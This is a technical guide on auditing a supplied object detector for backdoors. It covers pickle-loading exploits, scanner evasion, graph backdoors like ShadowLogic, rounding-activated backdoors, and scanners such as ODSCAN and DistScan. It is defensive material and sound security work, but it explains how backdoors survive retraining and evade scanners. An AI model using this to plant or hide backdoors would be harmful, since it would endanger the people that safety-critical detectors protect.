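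Inspecting the images also won't help if the attacker controls the training process, as in BadDet+, and hands over a clean dataset. The team could train its own detector on the audited images, from scratch or from base weights it trusts, but many buyers lack the equipment or expertise. A team that has to use the supplier's detector will need to examine the delivered files too.

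## Inspecting the model file, its code and its weights

An attacker can hide something harmful in three parts of a delivered detector, each of which needs its own check: the code that runs when someone loads the file, the computation graph and the weights. Malicious loading code can take over the computer without changing any predictions. The computation graph is the sequence of operations that turns an image into bounding boxes, and an attacker can add a branch that removes pedestrians from the output under some condition. An attacker can also leave the graph alone and alter the weights so that the standard operations give wrong results when a trigger appears.

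### Files that run code on loading

PyTorch, a framework used to train many detectors, traditionally saves models with pickle, Python's general format for storing objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions that Python executes to rebuild an object. Most of the instructions in a detector's file create containers and fill them with weights, but others can import a Python function and call it with arguments taken from the file. A legitimate file may need this to rebuild a custom detection head, but a malicious file can use it to run system commands before the model finishes loading.

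Pickle is still common. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found pickle-based models in 9.3% of them, including some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM.

Safetensors is a safer format that stores only the names, shapes and values of the weights. It has no instructions for importing or calling functions, so a file can't run code this way. The code that builds the detector has to come from elsewhere, such as a Python package or a script supplied with the weights, and the team needs to check that code as well.

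A safe file format is no evidence that the weights are clean. If someone saved one of the poisoned BadDet detectors as safetensors, the file would load without running any code, and the detector would still draw a "person" box around the trigger patch.

PyTorch now loads pickle files by default with a restricted "weights-only" loader, which blocks any import that isn't on an approved list. Restricted loaders also reject many benign models. PickleBall, a research tool of this type, rejected 51 of 252 benign models, including 36 of 51 YOLO models. An engineer whose detector won't load may be tempted to turn off the restriction, which would remove the protection.

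The alternative is a file scanner, which reads the instructions without executing them and reports suspicious ones. Qin and colleagues, who developed the scanner DITTO, tested four scanners on 959 benign and 92 malicious models.

| File scanner | Files it could read | Malicious files missed | Benign files flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 8.4% | 4.9% |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 0% | 28.7% |
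| Fickling | 98.9% | 1.2% | 99.5% |
| DITTO | 100% | 0% | 0.7% |

The last two columns leave out files that the scanner couldn't read, which makes the older tools look better than they are. ModelScan missed seven malicious files, and its 8.4% miss rate implies that it read only 83 of the 92. Counting the nine unread files as misses raises the rate to 16 of 92, or about 17%. PickleScan's 0% also leaves out seven malicious files packaged so that the machine-learning framework would find the pickle code but the scanner would not. A team should therefore treat "could not scan" as a failed check.

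False alarms are a particular problem for YOLO users. Hugging Face had labelled 21 of the models "unsafe", but Qin and colleagues found nothing malicious in any of them. Most were fine-tuned Ultralytics YOLO models that use getattr, a built-in Python function that fetches part of an object by name. Attacks can use getattr too, so a scanner has to check what the file does with it. DITTO uses a language model to check whether the relevant instructions look like ordinary model loading. The result depends on the language model, and with one substitute DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files.

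*ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) reports an attack with a 63% evasion rate across ten scanners, which also got past PyTorch's weights-only loader. DITTO skips further analysis of imports on that loader's approved list, so its perfect detection score doesn't show that it would catch this attack. It is safer to open an untrusted pickle file on an isolated machine with no network connection or stored passwords, copy out the weights and save them as safetensors.

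### Extra branches in the graph

Many teams use the ONNX format to move a trained detector to its final hardware. An ONNX file contains both the computation graph and the weights, so someone who can edit the file can change how the detector works without retraining it. HiddenLayer's *A Novel Method for Implanting Codeless Backdoors in AI Models* (2024) announced one such technique, ShadowLogic.

HiddenLayer, which sells a scanner for such backdoors, demonstrated one on a YOLO detector. The altered detector worked normally until it found a person and a cup in the same scene, and then dropped the "person" detection. At the junction, a pedestrian carrying a coffee could disappear from the output. The company showed the effect in a side-by-side comparison but gave no success rate.

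An edit like this is visible in the graph. In the original YOLO model, the class scores go straight to the output. The altered version has extra operations that read the scores for small, medium and large objects, followed by a conditional step that outputs either the normal result or one without the person.

To find such additions, the junction team can build the detector from the official source code and export it to ONNX with the same software version, input size and settings. A program then compares the operations and connections in this graph with those in the supplied model's graph. The weights don't have to match. Reese and colleagues consider this check relatively straightforward, because suppliers mostly use well-known architectures and should be able to justify any changes to them.

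Some differences are harmless. Export software often merges neighbouring operations, and it may add non-maximum suppression to the end of the graph, which introduces more comparisons and selections. The team therefore needs to explain every difference and can't rely on looking for suspicious operations.

Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) argue in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* that a backdoor in the architecture can survive retraining only if it has a direct path from the input image to the output with no learnable weights along it. Otherwise, training could adjust the weights on the path to cancel the backdoor. They suggest rejecting any architecture with such a weight-free path. This rule might not catch HiddenLayer's YOLO backdoor, which reads the detector's own class scores instead of the image, but a comparison of the whole graph would.

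The comparison requires a trustworthy reference graph. A supplier's custom architecture may have no published version, and Bober-Irizar and colleagues note that networks designed by automated search are so irregular that an added branch is hard to spot by eye. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) proposes that an expert check a graph once and sign it, so that software can compare later copies automatically. The proposal covers the training graph, where a backdoor attack may add terms to the training objective. An honest supplier could use it to catch an employee who had secretly added a penalty like the one in BadDet+.

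Retraining does not remove architectural backdoors. Bober-Irizar and colleagues reset all the weights in image classifiers with three kinds of backdoor, then retrained the models on photographs of faces. The two backdoors stored in the weights disappeared, but the trigger for the architectural one still reduced accuracy to the level of random guessing. The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) cites a similar test on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, in which an architectural backdoor succeeded 96.2% of the time after retraining and a weight-based one less than 2%. The junction team's detector could therefore still have the backdoor if the team retrained it on audited images but reused the supplier's model code.

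Fine-tuning and format conversion don't remove graph backdoors. In *Persistent Backdoors* (2025), HiddenLayer researchers Ring and Divyanshu built a small classifier that decides whether a person is in view. Their graph backdoor worked on every triggered image, both before and after fine-tuning. It also survived conversion from PyTorch to ONNX and then to TensorRT, NVIDIA's format for fast inference. A weight-based backdoor in the same classifier worked on 73.8% of triggered images before fine-tuning and 35.7% after. The clean model gave the attacker's answer on 36.2% of triggered images, so the weight-based backdoor had no measurable effect left. This was a weak backdoor in a tiny model, and the ghost boxes in BadDet survived fine-tuning much better.

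### Comparing the weights with a trusted ancestor

If the graph is standard and the team has a trusted copy of the base model, it can compare the delivered model's weights with the base model's. Reese and colleagues found that a known source model made backdoors significantly easier to detect, because testers could examine just the difference between it and the model under test. If the delivered model closely resembles a public one, the team can download the original too.

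The team first matches the layers by name and shape. For each layer l, it then calculates the relative change

rₗ = ‖wₗ − uₗ‖ / ‖uₗ‖,

where uₗ is the list of weights in the ancestor and wₗ the list in the delivered model. The double bars mean the square root of the sum of squares.

Ordinary fine-tuning also adjusts every weight that the engineers haven't frozen, usually by a small amount at each training step. If the new detector has different classes, the engineers replace the layer that produces the class scores, so the new layer can't be compared with the ancestor's. Some layers also keep running averages of the images they process, and these can shift even when the weights are frozen. A non-zero rₗ is therefore normal in most layers, but if the supplier claims to have frozen a layer, its weights should match the ancestor's exactly.

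rₗ can also be small when an attacker has changed a few weights by a lot. For example, suppose a layer has a million weights, each about 0.05 in size, so that ‖uₗ‖ is 0.05 × √1,000,000 = 50. If fine-tuning moves every weight by 0.002, the difference has size 2 and rₗ is 4%. If an attacker instead changes ten weights by 0.5 each, the difference has size 0.5 × √10, or about 1.6, and rₗ is only about 3%. The attacker's edit gives a smaller rₗ than fine-tuning does, although each weight the attacker changed moved 250 times as far. The team should therefore also record the largest change in each layer and how many weights changed.

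Small edits of this kind are realistic, at least in language models. Reese and colleagues describe a method, BadEdit, that plants a backdoor by changing selected layers using only 15 clean examples and their poisoned counterparts. Such an edit would stand out if the rest of the model still matched the ancestor, but later fine-tuning would make it hard to distinguish from many other small changes. Fine-tuning might also remove the backdoor. When Bober-Irizar and colleagues fine-tuned a traffic-sign classifier, a hand-edited backdoor disappeared after a single pass through the new data. An intruder would do better to edit the weights after training, so the supplier's saved copy from the end of training is the most useful reference for finding such edits.

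A backdoor that the supplier's model learned from poisoned images is harder to find this way, because poisoned fine-tuning, like clean fine-tuning, spreads small changes over many weights. The team could fine-tune the ancestor several times on clean images to see how much each layer normally changes. If a layer's change fell far outside that range, the team would have reason to question the supplier and analyze the weights statistically, although different training settings could also explain it. The comparison would not reveal a backdoor that the ancestor already contained.

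### How conversion can activate a backdoor

The file a team inspects is often not the one that runs on the camera. To make a detector smaller and faster, engineers may quantise it, which means storing its weights with fewer bits, for example 8 instead of 32. This rounds the weights slightly. An attacker who controls training can choose weights that keep a backdoor inactive until they are rounded.

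*Qu-ANTI-zation* (2021) demonstrated this with classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. The trigger worked 9% to 29% of the time at full precision and 96% to 100% of the time with the weights reduced to 4 bits. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) repeated the attack and found success rates above 90% at 8 bits. The attacker doesn't need to tamper with the conversion software. *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021) describes a version that relies on the default settings of two common tools, TFLite and PyTorch Mobile. It also notes that users who check for backdoors tend to inspect only the full-precision model.

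A compiler, which translates the graph into efficient instructions for particular hardware, can have the same effect without reducing the precision. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* gives a simple example in which a compiler simplifies

((0.1x + 0.3) − 0.1) / √1.0

to 0.1x + 0.2. The two are equal on paper, but computers round after each operation, so the results can differ very slightly. In ordinary classifiers, the researchers measured differences of less than one part in a million, too small to change any prediction in their sample. They then built models that amplified the difference when a trigger was present.

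Before compilation, the trigger had no effect on these models, and four backdoor detection methods found nothing unusual. After compilation, the trigger worked at least 96% of the time with each of three unmodified compilers, including ONNX Runtime, the standard software for running ONNX files. On clean images, the original and compiled models agreed more than 99.9% of the time, so a team that compared their outputs on ordinary photographs would conclude that the conversion had worked.

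The researchers could also make the backdoor work only with a particular compiler and type of hardware. One model's trigger succeeded 99.8% of the time with one compiler on a graphics card, but did no better than chance with the same compiler on an ordinary processor or with either of the other compilers. Testing the junction detector on an engineer's laptop could therefore miss a backdoor that works on the camera. These experiments used image classifiers and small language models, so they don't show how well the attacks would work on an object detector, but the software that converts detectors does the same kinds of rounding and reordering.

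The final version is harder to examine because compiled models usually lack the functions needed to calculate gradients, which many trigger-inversion methods rely on. With a quantised model, the team can copy the rounded weights back into PyTorch and scan that version. This would include the effect of the rounding but not of the compiler, so the team should also repeat its trigger tests on the camera itself.

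### A sequence for a PyTorch checkpoint deployed as ONNX

Suppose the supplier delivers the junction detector as a PyTorch checkpoint and the team will run it on the camera as an ONNX file. After checking the hash and signature, the team could take the following steps.

1. **Scan the checkpoint without loading it.** An instruction that runs system commands or opens a network connection is grounds to reject the file and warn the supplier. A warning about getattr in a YOLO model is probably harmless, but someone should look at how the file uses it. If the scanner can't read the file, the check has failed.

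2. **Extract the weights on an isolated machine.** The team tries the weights-only loader first and saves the result as safetensors. A refusal usually means that the file contains custom objects, and the team can ask the supplier for plain weights instead. Unexpected network traffic or new files during loading would suggest malicious code, and the team should then discard the extracted weights too, because the code could have altered them.

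3. **Load the weights into the published architecture.** The team uses the official code, not the supplier's script. Missing or extra weights mean that the supplier changed the architecture and needs to explain how. Added logic without learnable weights would not show up here, but it also stays behind, because the team has not copied the supplier's graph.

4. **Compare the weights with the trusted ancestor.** A change in a supposedly frozen layer contradicts the supplier's account. A few large changes in an otherwise identical model suggest a deliberate edit. Small changes throughout are what fine-tuning normally produces, whether or not the training images were poisoned.

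5. **Export to ONNX and compare the graph.** The team exports the detector itself and compares the result with an export of the published architecture. An unexplained branch points to the export software or the machine it runs on. If the supplier also provided an ONNX file, an extra branch found only in that file means that someone added it on the supplier's side, and the team should not use the file.

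6. **Test the version that will run.** If the camera needs a quantised or compiled model, the team runs it and the PyTorch original on the same images. Many different boxes on clean images suggest a faulty conversion. If a suspected trigger affects only the converted model, the conversion may have activated a backdoor, and the team should keep both versions for investigation.

7. **Record the final file.** The team hashes and signs the exact file it tested. A new compiler version, a different level of quantisation or a new camera chip means repeating step 6, even if the supplier's checkpoint hasn't changed.

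## Scanning a finished detector for a backdoor

Training on poisoned images produces an ordinary file with a standard graph, so a backdoored detector can pass a file inspection. Scanners look for the backdoor itself. Some search for a trigger, others compare the model's weights with those of other models, and a recent one counts the model's predictions on clean images. The junction team can run all of them before the camera goes into service and without a sample of the trigger, unlike TRACE, which checks incoming images while the detector is running.

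### Searching for a trigger

Trigger inversion tries to construct a patch that makes the model fail in a consistent way. For an image classifier, Shen, Cheng and colleagues, in *Django* (2023), write the aim as

minimise over m and p: average of L(f(x′), t) + β‖m‖₁, where x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·p.

Here x is a clean image and x′ is the same image with a patch on it. The pattern p contains the patch's colours, and the mask m determines where they go. The patch replaces the image where m is 1 and leaves it unchanged where m is 0. The loss L is small when the model f confidently predicts the suspected target class t. The term ‖m‖₁ adds up the values in the mask to measure the patch's size, and β determines how much that size counts towards the total. The program starts with an arbitrary patch and repeatedly changes m and p in the direction that lowers the total. Finding that direction requires gradients,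 and therefore access to the model's weights.

The size penalty is needed because a large enough patch can make any model misclassify an object. Pasting a picture of a stop sign over the whole van would make even a clean detector report a stop sign. A backdoor lets a much smaller patch do the same, so the scanner repeats the search for each pair of classes and flags the detector as suspicious if one pair needs an exceptionally small patch.

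Searching an object detector for a trigger is slow. The 80 classes in COCO give 80 × 79 = 6,320 pairs of an original class and a target class. SSD, a one-stage detector, produces 8,732 candidate boxes for each small image, and it isn't known in advance which of them the trigger affects. Neural Cleanse, an early scanner designed for classifiers, took about 120 hours to search one SSD model trained on COCO.

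Averaging the loss over all candidate boxes also misdirects the optimiser. Shen and colleagues put the real trigger on an object in a backdoored detector and looked at the 84 candidate boxes around it. The trigger changed the class of only about 10, and the scores of the others barely moved. The average loss therefore mostly reflects boxes that the backdoor doesn't affect. In a model with a disappearance backdoor, the loss fell below 0.1 while the patch hid no objects, because most of the boxes around an object already counted as background.

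Django uses a bell curve to weight each box, giving the most weight to boxes that are close to changing class and less to those that have already changed or show little sign of changing. AUROC measures how well a scanner ranks backdoored models above clean ones. Django's average AUROC on 168 detectors from the TrojAI competition was 0.913, compared with about 0.59 for older methods. Shen and colleagues focused mainly on relabelling and disappearance backdoors with fixed, polygon-shaped patches.

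### How ODSCAN narrows the search

Largely the same group then built a faster scanner that covers more kinds of backdoor (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, *ODSCAN*, 2024). This Cheng is not the author of the hair-dryer attack. ODSCAN needs the weights and about 20 clean images per class.

ODSCAN first chooses which pairs of classes to investigate. It puts random patches on or near the objects in clean images, runs the detector, and looks at the candidate boxes that overlap each object with an IoU of at least 0.5. For each true class, it averages the scores that these boxes give to every other class. If pedestrians with random patches get unusually high scores for "traffic cone", ODSCAN investigates that pair. In the poisoned training data, only a small patch separates a pedestrian from a "traffic cone", so training brings the two classes closer together, and the raised scores often appear even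 without the real trigger.

ODSCAN keeps the five pairs with the highest scores. In a test on 36 backdoored models, these five included the attacker's pair for 35 of them. A scan took 449 seconds with this step and 8,565 seconds without it.

ODSCAN also counts the background as a class, so it can treat other effects as relabelling. A pedestrian who disappears has changed from "pedestrian" to "background", and a ghost pedestrian has changed from "background" to "pedestrian". If a trigger moves a box, the old location has changed to background and the new location has changed from background to the object's class.

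For each pair, ODSCAN then looks for a patch and for the boxes it affects at the same time. It minimises

Σ bᵢ · sᵢ · L(i, t),

where L(i, t) is the loss of candidate box i for target class t, and sᵢ is that box's current confidence in t. If the pair starts with a real object, bᵢ is 1 for boxes that overlap the object sufficiently and −1 for the rest. The first 20 rounds leave out sᵢ, so all the boxes near the object count equally and a few begin to stand out. In the last 10 rounds, a box with a confidence of 0.2 in "traffic cone" counts 200 times as much as one with 0.001. This has the same purpose as Django's bell curve. In a test on 12 backdoored and 12 clean models, ODSCAN found 11 of the backdoors with this box selection and 9 without it.

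The shape of the patch matters because attackers can train a detector to respond only to the exact trigger. A general mask tends to produce scattered dots, which such a detector ignores. ODSCAN starts with a small square and cuts it with four lines, whose positions depend on eight adjustable numbers. What remains can be a triangle, a rectangle or another polygon. If one line crosses the two axes at a and b, a pixel at (x, y) is on the inner side when

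v = bx + ay − ab > 0.

A yes-or-no test gives the optimiser no gradient, so ODSCAN uses tanh(γv)/2 + 0.5 instead. With γ = 10, this function gives 0.88 at v = 0.1 and 0.12 at v = −0.1, which blurs the edge slightly and lets the optimiser move it gradually. ODSCAN found only 6 of the 12 backdoors in the same 24 models when it used a plain square.

Finally, ODSCAN tests the patch it has found and flags the model only if the patch works on at least 60% of the images and the detector's average confidence in the target class is at least 0.8. Cheng and colleagues added the second condition because clean detectors have natural trojans, and patches that exploit them often work more than half the time, though usually with lower confidence. Without the confidence condition, ODSCAN found all 12 backdoors but flagged 4 of the 12 clean models instead of 1.

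Cheng and colleagues report an average accuracy of 0.94 for ODSCAN on 594 models, 304 of them clean and 290 backdoored (the paper's abstract gives higher counts). In round 10 of the TrojAI competition, ODSCAN had an AUROC of 0.951, behind the winner's 0.963. It won the harder round 13 with 0.926, and the next best entry had 0.763. A scan in that round took about seven minutes.

The competition scores are the better evidence, because the organisers calculated them on models that the teams could not see. Cheng and colleagues chose the limits of 60% and 0.8 after running ODSCAN on the competition's training models, and they used the same models in their own evaluation, so the 0.94 is probably a little optimistic. In a test close to the junction camera's case, ODSCAN was 95% accurate on 20 detectors trained on KITTI's street scenes, half of which had a backdoor that made them label pedestrians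 as cars.

### Comparing weights with those of other models

Weight analysis examines a model's weights directly, without searching for a trigger or using test images. The scanner summarises each layer in a few numbers, and a classifier trained on many clean and backdoored models determines which group these numbers resemble. Reese and colleagues list the statistics that the TrojAI teams used. The simplest are the minimum, maximum, mean, median and standard deviation of a layer's weights, and how lopsided their distribution is. Others measure the overall size of the weights or their singular values, which describe how strongly the layer stretches its input in different directions.

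One of the simplest tests works on classifiers with a backdoor that sends every image to the same class. The last layer has one row of weights per class, and the row for the attacker's class tends to have an unusually large sum, because that class has to accept triggered images of every kind. Suppose the five sums in a small classifier are 10, 11, 11, 12 and 20. Dixon's Q test, a standard check for a single outlier, divides the gap next to the suspicious value by the whole range:

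Q = (20 − 12) / (20 − 10) = 0.8.

For five normally distributed numbers, a value this high would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. The figures are invented, and an object detector might not show the same pattern, especially if its backdoor hides objects.

Even this test works better with reference models, because the normal variation in the last layer depends on the architecture and the training data. The other methods require them. For example, the junction team cannot interpret a standard deviation of 0.04 in the twelfth layer without knowing the typical values for clean and backdoored models of the same type. If the supplier will not provide such models, the team would have to train dozens itself, and its backdoored ones would contain only the triggers it had thought of.

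Another difficulty is that the order of the weights is partly arbitrary. Two hidden units can swap places, together with their connections, without changing what the model does. Comparing weights position by position can therefore show large differences between two equivalent models. Sorting the weights in each layer removes the problem but discards information. For small digit classifiers trained from random weights, sorting raised the AUROC of one method from 0.54 to 0.87. For a group of models from round 11 of TrojAI, which mostly used networks fine-tuned from pre-trained weights, sorting lowered its AUROC from 1.0 to 0.8.

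Weight analysis also becomes less reliable as models grow. A large network can spread a backdoor over many tiny changes that are hard to distinguish from the normal differences between models, whereas a small network needs most of its weights for its ordinary task, so the changes stand out. Reese and colleagues found that detection accuracy fell as model size increased on a fixed dataset, but they advise caution about the cause, because a larger model also produces more statistics and the classifier needs more reference models to learn which of them matter.

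The two object-detection rounds of TrojAI show how badly such a scanner can generalise. The models in round 10 were all trained on COCO and covered two architectures and two backdoor effects. Round 13 had several datasets, three architectures and four effects, and the teams received only 185 models for training their scanners, some with about 44 million weights.

| Scanner | AUROC in round 10 | AUROC in round 13 |
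|---|---|---|
| Linear weight analysis, seven versions | 0.90 to 0.96 | 0.51 to 0.56 |
| ODSCAN | 0.951 | 0.926 |
| Best entry from another team | 0.963 | 0.763 |

The linear method, which looks for a weighted sum of the weights that separates clean models from backdoored ones, did little better than guessing in round 13. Much of this drop is probably due to overfitting, in which a scanner learns the peculiarities of its reference models instead of the general signs of a backdoor. A richer set of weight statistics did better in the same round, reaching 0.75, but was still far behind ODSCAN. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the winner of round 10 also relied partly on reference models. A buyer who sees a high score for a weight-based scanner should therefore ask whether the test models had the same architecture and training data as the reference models.

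### DistScan's comparison of class frequencies

DistScan, which Wang and colleagues published in August 2026, needs neither a trigger nor the weights. It relies on the observation that a detector learns how common each class was in its training data. If 60% of the training boxes were cars, about 60% of a clean model's pre-NMS predictions should be cars. A poisoned model's predictions depart from this balance even when the trigger is absent.

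DistScan runs the detector on a few hundred clean images and discards pre-NMS predictions with a confidence below 0.0005. An operator would use a far higher threshold, so the remaining predictions include many that would never appear in the final output. DistScan then calculates each class's share of the remaining predictions, which gives a list, B. The expected shares, R, are each class's share of the training boxes.

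The score is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two lists. To calculate it, DistScan takes their average, M = (B + R)/2, measures how far each list is from M, and averages the two results:

D = ½ Σ B log₂(B/M) + ½ Σ R log₂(R/M).

The sums run over the classes. D is 0 if the two lists are identical and, with base-2 logarithms, 1 if they have no class in common. Comparing each list with M avoids a division by zero when the detector never predicts a rare class.

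Suppose a detector for the junction has three classes, and its 10,000 training boxes consist of 6,000 cars, 3,000 pedestrians and 1,000 stop signs. The team tests two models and keeps 2,000 pre-NMS predictions from each. All figures in this example are assumed.

| Class | Training share (R) | Model A predictions | Model A share | Model B predictions | Model B share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.60 | 1,160 | 0.58 | 800 | 0.40 |
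| Pedestrian | 0.30 | 640 | 0.32 | 1,000 | 0.50 |
| Stop sign | 0.10 | 200 | 0.10 | 200 | 0.10 |

For model B, the average list M is 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10. The first sum is

0.40 log₂(0.40/0.50) + 0.50 log₂(0.50/0.40) + 0.10 log₂(0.10/0.10) = 0.0322,

and the second is

0.60 log₂(0.60/0.50) + 0.30 log₂(0.30/0.40) + 0.10 log₂(0.10/0.10) = 0.0333.

Adding half of each gives D ≈ 0.033 for model B. The same calculation for model A gives about 0.0004. With a threshold of 0.01, the team would flag B and pass A.

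The class whose share has shifted can suggest which kind of backdoor to look for. Wang and colleagues found that backdoors that relabel objects or create ghost objects raise the share of the attacker's class, while a disappearance backdoor lowers the share of the class it hides. Model B predicts too many pedestrians, so the team might first look for a trigger that creates them. The two Detector Collapse attacks, however, shifted many classes at once.

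The team has to choose images that suit the detector's architecture. For a one-stage detector, it uses whole photographs. For a two-stage detector, Wang and colleagues cut out single objects, ten per class, because its classification head learns from proposed regions rather than whole scenes.

In a test on 288 detectors, 216 of which had a backdoor that affected the whole scene, DistScan classified 97% of the models correctly on average. The backdoors relabelled every object, made the detector miss every object or flooded the image with false boxes. MIA, a scanner that compares the two stages of a two-stage detector, gave erratic results. Its AUROC on the flooding attack was 0.00, meaning it consistently rated the backdoored models as less suspicious than the clean ones.

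### Conflicting results for ODSCAN

Wang and colleagues also ran ODSCAN on these models, and it flagged none of them, clean or backdoored. Its accuracy in each of the 12 combinations of attack, dataset and architecture was therefore exactly 50%. Cheng and colleagues had tested ODSCAN on one of the same attacks, BadDet's global relabelling, and found it almost perfect:

| Test by | Detector | Training images | Backdoored models found | Clean models flagged |
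|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | SSD | Synthetic street scenes | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Cheng and colleagues | Faster R-CNN | Synthetic street scenes | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Cheng and colleagues | YOLOv3 | Synthetic street scenes | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Wang and colleagues | YOLOv5 | VOC | 0 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| Wang and colleagues | YOLOv5 | COCO | 0 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| Wang and colleagues | Faster R-CNN | VOC | 0 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
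| Wang and colleagues | Faster R-CNN | COCO | 0 of 18 | 0 of 18 |

Wang and colleagues argue that ODSCAN looks for a patch that turns one particular class into another, while a scene-wide backdoor has no such pair. This is convincing for the flooding attack, which produces false boxes of many classes, but less so for global relabelling. A trigger that turns everything into a bus also turns pedestrians into buses, so ODSCAN should be able to find it from that pair or any other with bus as the target. Cheng and colleagues explain their own success in the same way.

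ODSCAN's formula may contribute to the failures. When ODSCAN starts from an object, the formula counts boxes elsewhere in the image negatively, which discourages a patch that changes the whole scene. But ODSCAN still found global relabelling on the synthetic street scenes.

A mismatch in the trigger's size is a more likely cause. ODSCAN searches for a patch inside a square of a fixed width, normally about 6% of the image. In a test by Cheng and colleagues, it found 11 of 12 backdoors at that width but only 5 at 12% and 3 at 25%. Wang and colleagues randomly varied the size, pattern and position of their triggers, and report that the search becomes intractable when the scanner doesn't know them. Raising the number of optimisation steps from 30 to 100 did not help.

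Wang and colleagues also blame the trigger's pattern, saying that ODSCAN can only produce patches of a single colour and so cannot recover a chessboard. But in the ODSCAN paper, the colours can vary within the patch, and the scanner recovers a trigger that looks like a traffic sign. Cheng and colleagues also say that they followed BadDet's original setup, which uses a chessboard trigger. The released program may differ from the published method, or Wang and colleagues may have run it with more restrictive settings.

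The type of image probably also matters. Cheng and colleagues tested global relabelling on synthetic street scenes, and some of the models they had used to choose ODSCAN's limits came from the same scenes. Photographs from VOC and COCO are more varied, although ODSCAN had done well on other COCO models in the competition. Wang and colleagues also have an interest in the comparison, because ODSCAN is a rival to their own scanner. Careful tuning might improve ODSCAN's results, but the junction team doesn't know the size of the trigger either.

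ODSCAN also performed poorly in these tests on attacks that were not scene-wide. Wang and colleagues added 360 models in 18 new settings, including attacks on single objects. ODSCAN's mean AUROC across them was 0.58. Six of the settings appear to be scene-wide attacks on new architectures. If ODSCAN did no better than chance (0.5) on those, it would have averaged about 0.62 on the other 12, far below its scores in the competition. A clean result from ODSCAN is therefore meaningful only for triggers of roughly the size it assumes, in detectors similar to those it has worked on before.

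### How far to trust DistScan's figures

In their tests of DistScan and other scanners, Wang and colleagues set each scanner's threshold to the value that gave the highest accuracy on the models being tested. A buyer with a single detector of unknown status can't do this. Wang and colleagues also describe a more realistic way to set the threshold, using only clean models, but the buyer would still need several clean detectors of the same type.

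DistScan raised no false alarms in 11 of the 12 settings. Each setting had only 18 clean models, however, and a scanner with a substantial false-alarm rate can pass 18 by luck. If the true rate is q, the chance of no false alarms in 18 independent models is (1 − q)¹⁸. This equals 5% when

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/18) ≈ 0.153.

A result of 0 out of 18 is compatible with a false-alarm rate of about 15%. The real uncertainty is greater, because Wang and colleagues chose the threshold after seeing the scores.

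The method is also sensitive to its settings on two-stage detectors. Using whole photographs instead of cut-out objects lowered its accuracy for Faster R-CNN on VOC from 96% to 68%. On COCO, raising the confidence cut-off from 0.0005 to 0.001 lowered accuracy from 95% to 68%. These changes affected accuracy much less for YOLOv5. Wang and colleagues chose the settings that worked best on these models, so someone with a different two-stage detector might need different values and not know it.

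On the 360 additional models, which included YOLOv8 and DETR, DistScan's mean AUROC was 0.87, compared with about 0.97 in the main tests. At 0.87, a clean model would score higher than a backdoored one in about 13 of every 100 random pairs. DistScan still had the best result in every new setting, and 0.87 is probably a better guide to its performance on an unfamiliar detector than the 97% accuracy.

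An honest supplier could cause a false alarm by showing the detector extra examples of rare classes during training, a common way to improve accuracy on them, because the predictions would then differ from the raw class counts. A dishonest supplier could hide the backdoor by running the detector, finding which class frequencies would give a low score, and reporting those as the training counts. The junction team should calculate the counts from the annotations if it has them.

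### What an alarm means when backdoors are rare

Researchers usually test scanners on pools in which about half of the models have a backdoor. Backdoored detectors are presumably much rarer in practice, so a larger share of alarms would be false. Suppose that one model in 1,000 is backdoored, and that a scanner catches 94% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 6% of clean ones. These figures are assumptions, but the last two are close to the 95.4% and 5.9% that Cheng and colleagues measured for ODSCAN on competition models.

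Out of 100,000 models, 100 would have a backdoor and the scanner would flag 94 of them. It would also flag 6% of the 99,900 clean models, or 5,994. The share of alarms that are true is then

94 / (94 + 5,994) ≈ 1.5%.

About 64 of every 65 alarms would be false. The result depends heavily on how common backdoors are, which nobody knows:

| Assumed share of backdoored models | True alarms per 100,000 models | False alarms per 100,000 models | Share of alarms that are true |
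|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 94 | 5,994 | 1.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 940 | 5,940 | 14% |
| 1 in 10 | 9,400 | 5,400 | 64% |
| 1 in 2 | 47,000 | 3,000 | 94% |

An alarm is therefore more credible if the team already has reason to suspect the model. If the junction detector came from an anonymous uploader, or its weights contain changes the supplier can't explain, the second or third row may be more accurate than the first. An alarm on a well-documented model from a known supplier is probably false, and the team should investigate it before accusing anyone.

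A second scanner can help. If it had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, alarms from both would raise the chance of a backdoor from 0.1% to about 20%. But scanners are unlikely to be fully independent. Two scanners that search for patches could both find the same natural trojan, so running DistScan alongside trigger inversion should add more information than running a second version of trigger inversion.

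If one model in 1,000 is backdoored, a scanner's false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.09% for half of its alarms to be true. Demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence would require testing the scanner on roughly 3,200 clean models without a single false alarm. The largest test described here had about 300.

A pass lowers the chance of a backdoor. In the first row of the table, 93,906 clean models and 6 backdoored ones would pass, so the chance falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 15,700. This assumes that the scanner's 94% detection rate applies to the backdoor in question. ODSCAN detected none of the scene-wide backdoors in DistScan's tests, so passing its scan would not have lowered the chance of one.

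### Weak, adapted and undetectable backdoors

The backdoors in these tests were also unusually effective. The TrojAI detectors that Cheng and colleagues used had attack success rates above 90%, and Wang and colleagues kept a backdoored model in their main pool only if the trigger reduced its mAP almost to zero. With its 60% limit, ODSCAN would probably pass a detector whose trigger worked on 30% of images, even if it recovered the trigger exactly. A 30% success rate may be enough for an attacker who can try every day. Some of the relabelling backdoors in BadDet fell well below that level after fine-tuning.

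Reese and colleagues studied how easily backdoors with a low success rate can be detected, but only in language models. They used a question-answering round and a round with large pre-trained models, so their results don't establish the success rate at which a scanner would begin to miss backdoors in object detectors.

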